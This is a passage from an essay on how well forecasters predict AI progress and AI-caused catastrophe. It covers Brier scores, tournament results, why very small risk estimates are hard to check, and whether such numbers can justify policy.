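The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

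| Event | Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | yes | no |
| Open-source equal of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | yes | yes |
| Joint commitment by three leading companies before 2027 | 50% | yes | no |
| Both candidates discuss AI in a 2024 debate | 40% | no | no |
| US president opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | no | no |
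| Average Brier score | | 0.29 | 0.15 |

On the lenient reading, the participants did slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time, but on the strict reading they did a good deal better. The whole difference comes from the executive order, because a forecast of 50% gets the same score whatever happens. Five questions are too few to show whether the participants had any skill. The verdict on the 80% probability of a moderate catastrophe also depends on the reading.

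### Famous problems and a gold medal

The adversarial collaboration included a question about whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030. The eligible problems were the Collatz conjecture, the open problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the skeptics' was 20%.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof produced with the company's Claude model. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

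Under the rules that Rosenberg and colleagues published, AI gets the credit for a solution if people found the key pieces by prompting it. It seems hard to dispute that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets this condition. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search for about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, and he doesn't yet understand the whole proof.

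Both groups thought this unlikely, but it happened years before the deadline. The skeptics came closer, so people who worry less about AI don't always expect less of it. However, these were ten-minute forecasts, and one question is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

The participants' conditional forecasts are more revealing. If AI solved one of the problems, among the most striking achievements on the organisers' list, it would barely change either group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

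The tournament provides much more evidence. Its organisers score 38 of its 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
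|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. But both were too optimistic about climate technology, and there the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected faster change in general, which would explain both results.

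The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual did worse than two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. That is a reason to trust the tournament's medians more than the workshop's, which came from far fewer people.

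The institute also tested whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so we can't judge from forecasters' accuracy so far whether the workshop's 2% or the superforecasters' 0.01% is nearer the truth.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI still give some reason to think that 0.01% is too low. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9%. If the superforecasters now raised their 1% to 10%, and all their risk of a global catastrophe depended on such AI, their 0.01% would become 0.1%, a twentieth of the workshop's figure. Underrating AI matters less for the probability of a moderate catastrophe, because today's systems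 could already cause one.

### Why the rare event is harder to judge

By the deadline, it will be fairly clear whether 80% was a sensible forecast for a moderate catastrophe, at least if people can agree on what counts as a disaster, but it will not be clear whether 2% was sensible for a global one. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives a global catastrophe a 2% chance and one who gives it 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens, the chance that the first forecaster is right falls only from 50% to 49.5%. If the two had instead given a moderate catastrophe 80% and 20%, and none happened, that chance would fall from 50% to 20%.

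Repeated trials would help, but there is only one world to observe. Even if the 2% were correct, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no global catastrophe in about 150 separate periods like the one from 2023 to 2030:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

That is roughly a thousand years of observation, during which AI would hardly stay the same.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because a habit of overstating very small risks can hardly be detected in it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%, and so would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster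 had the better Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure.

The habit also seems common. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which the institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. After the researchers showed them eight or ten rare events with their known probabilities, the same people's median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

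The second answer isn't necessarily better. When the researchers took the smallest probabilities off the list, several people chose the smallest one left, which suggests they meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. Comparisons can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000.

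Superforecasters and experts have more practice with probabilities, but the institute had not tried the experiment on them when Karger gave the interview in 2024. If they behave at all like the public, the workshop's 2% could be far too high. The 80% is much less vulnerable to this problem, because most people have some sense of the difference between an 80% chance and a 40% one.

Incentives are a further problem. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, a forecaster who predicted it may not live to collect a prize, and the organisers may not be around to award one. If prizes are paid only when no catastrophe happens, forecasters maximise their winnings by giving it a probability of zero. This would tend to make forecasts of a global catastrophe too low, but it hardly affects forecasts of a moderate one, after which prizes could still be paid.

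Narayanan and Kapoor see an opposite incentive, to give higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to choose the high end of their range. Both incentives may have had little effect on people at a two-day workshop, who may not have thought much about scores.

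A catastrophe would not necessarily show who had good judgement either. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that it is misleading to judge forecasters only by the extreme events that happened, because someone who constantly predicts disaster will do well. In data from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists, those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. If AI did kill 800 million people, people would probably admire whoever had given it a 90% chance, even if 2% had been the more reasonable forecast in 2023.

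### How one answer can move the median

With only five or six answers per question, chance matters more for the 2% than for the 80%. Suppose that five people answer both questions as follows:

| | Five answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 2%, 5% | 0.1% |
| Moderate catastrophe | 50%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 90% | 75% |

The person who gave 0.05% for a global catastrophe and 70% for a moderate one then falls ill, and a replacement gives 3% and 85%. The median for a moderate catastrophe rises from 75% to 80%, which few readers would notice, while the median for a global catastrophe rises by a factor of 20, from 0.1% to 2%.

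The numbers are invented, but the tournament's forecasts varied at least this widely. The opposite replacement would have lowered the median by as much. The 80% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, because the true probability can't exceed 100%, while the 2% could be too high by a factor of hundreds.

### Do worried people overestimate every danger?

Selection bias can push both figures upward. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it natural to think the change could be terrible. They suspect that forecasters are a skewed sample too, because worry about AI draws people into forecasting.

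Both kinds of people then spend time with others who agree with them. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.1% on the same news, but would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk. Ten forecasters who agree may therefore have far fewer than ten independent opinions, though it may be sensible for each to learn from people they trust.

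Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, finds signs in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that the tournament participants most worried about AI are more pessimistic in general. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Knowing about AI doesn't help anyone forecast natural disasters, so this fourteenfold difference probably reflects the participants' general outlook.

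The difference between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities doesn't by itself show which group is wrong. Clancy thinks the experts are more likely to be wrong, because people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes have a reason to make a career of studying them, while there is no obvious reason why people who are too optimistic would take up forecasting and do well at it. Superforecasters also find out when their forecasts were too optimistic, whereas experts may never get such feedback.

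Clancy also mentions a set of expert forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of the estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one took place. Clancy acknowledges that this is weak evidence. If attacks happen independently and the experts were right to expect 2.75, there was still about a 24% chance of one or none.

The institute's later accuracy study weakens the argument about feedback. Most short-range forecasting questions concern things that change slowly or events that don't happen, which is partly why predicting no change was so accurate. People who get feedback on such questions may learn to expect continuity. That would improve their forecasts about volcanoes but make their forecasts about AI worse, and the superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred an average probability of less than 10%.

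If the workshop's participants were unusually worried people, their general pessimism would still be a reason to lower its 2% estimate. As an extreme case, suppose they overestimated AI risk by the same factor of 14 that separates the two groups on natural disasters. The corrected figure would be about 0.14%, between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. This correction is surely too harsh, because it treats the entire difference in outlook as the worried side's mistake. It also doesn't account for how quickly AI has improved.

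Selection would also push the 80% figure up, but probably by less. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration disagreed far less about a single warning shot than about an existential catastrophe, so replacing worried forecasters with unworried ones would change the forecast for a small disaster much less than the forecast for a huge one.

### Are such estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and the industrial revolution and the extinction of other species are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

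The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a huge one should occur. There is no such theory for technological progress or for how governments will behave. The remaining way is to check the forecaster's own record, but this can't establish whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

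They conclude that the numbers are guesses, and that expressing a guess as a number makes it seem more reliable than it is. This matters because a democratic government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. The two authors still want governments to act, through policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

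Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to most of the basis for the 2%. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has more precedents than extinction, but none of them involved AI. The argument applies much less to the 80%, because many smaller AI incidents have already happened and people can count them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of more ordinary developments in AI if the outcome is clearly defined. As a warning, they cite a Metaculus forecast that gives a 96% chance of machines reaching "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. They agree with the 96%, but only because the question defines parity by results in graduate exams, which makes it nearly useless for policy. A high probability of a vaguely defined "moderate catastrophe" has the same weakness.

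A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that those who want to limit other people's freedom have to prove their case. This is a respectable principle about who must provide the evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

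Karger makes a more practical case for publishing the numbers. Officials who discuss a danger already assume it is large enough to deserve their time, and an explicit forecast lets others see and challenge that assumption. He compares this to the surveys of expected inflation and growth that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is generous to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because economists can soon check inflation forecasts against the actual figures.

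The best reply is that a government often doesn't need an accurate number. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use an economic model to estimate how much a society should pay to avoid extinction by AI, and they find that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety research. A simpler calculation makes the same point for a global catastrophe. Suppose that a precaution would halve the risk by 2030, that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and that the government values each life at $1 million:

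At a risk of 0.01%: 0.005% × 800 million = 40,000 lives, worth $40 billion

At a risk of 2%: 1% × 800 million = 8 million lives, worth $8 trillion

A testing programme that achieved this for $10 billion would be worthwhile on either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor might well support it too, if it had other benefits. A halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion would be worthwhile at 2% but far from worthwhile at 0.01%, so the case for a measure that expensive depends on which estimate is used.
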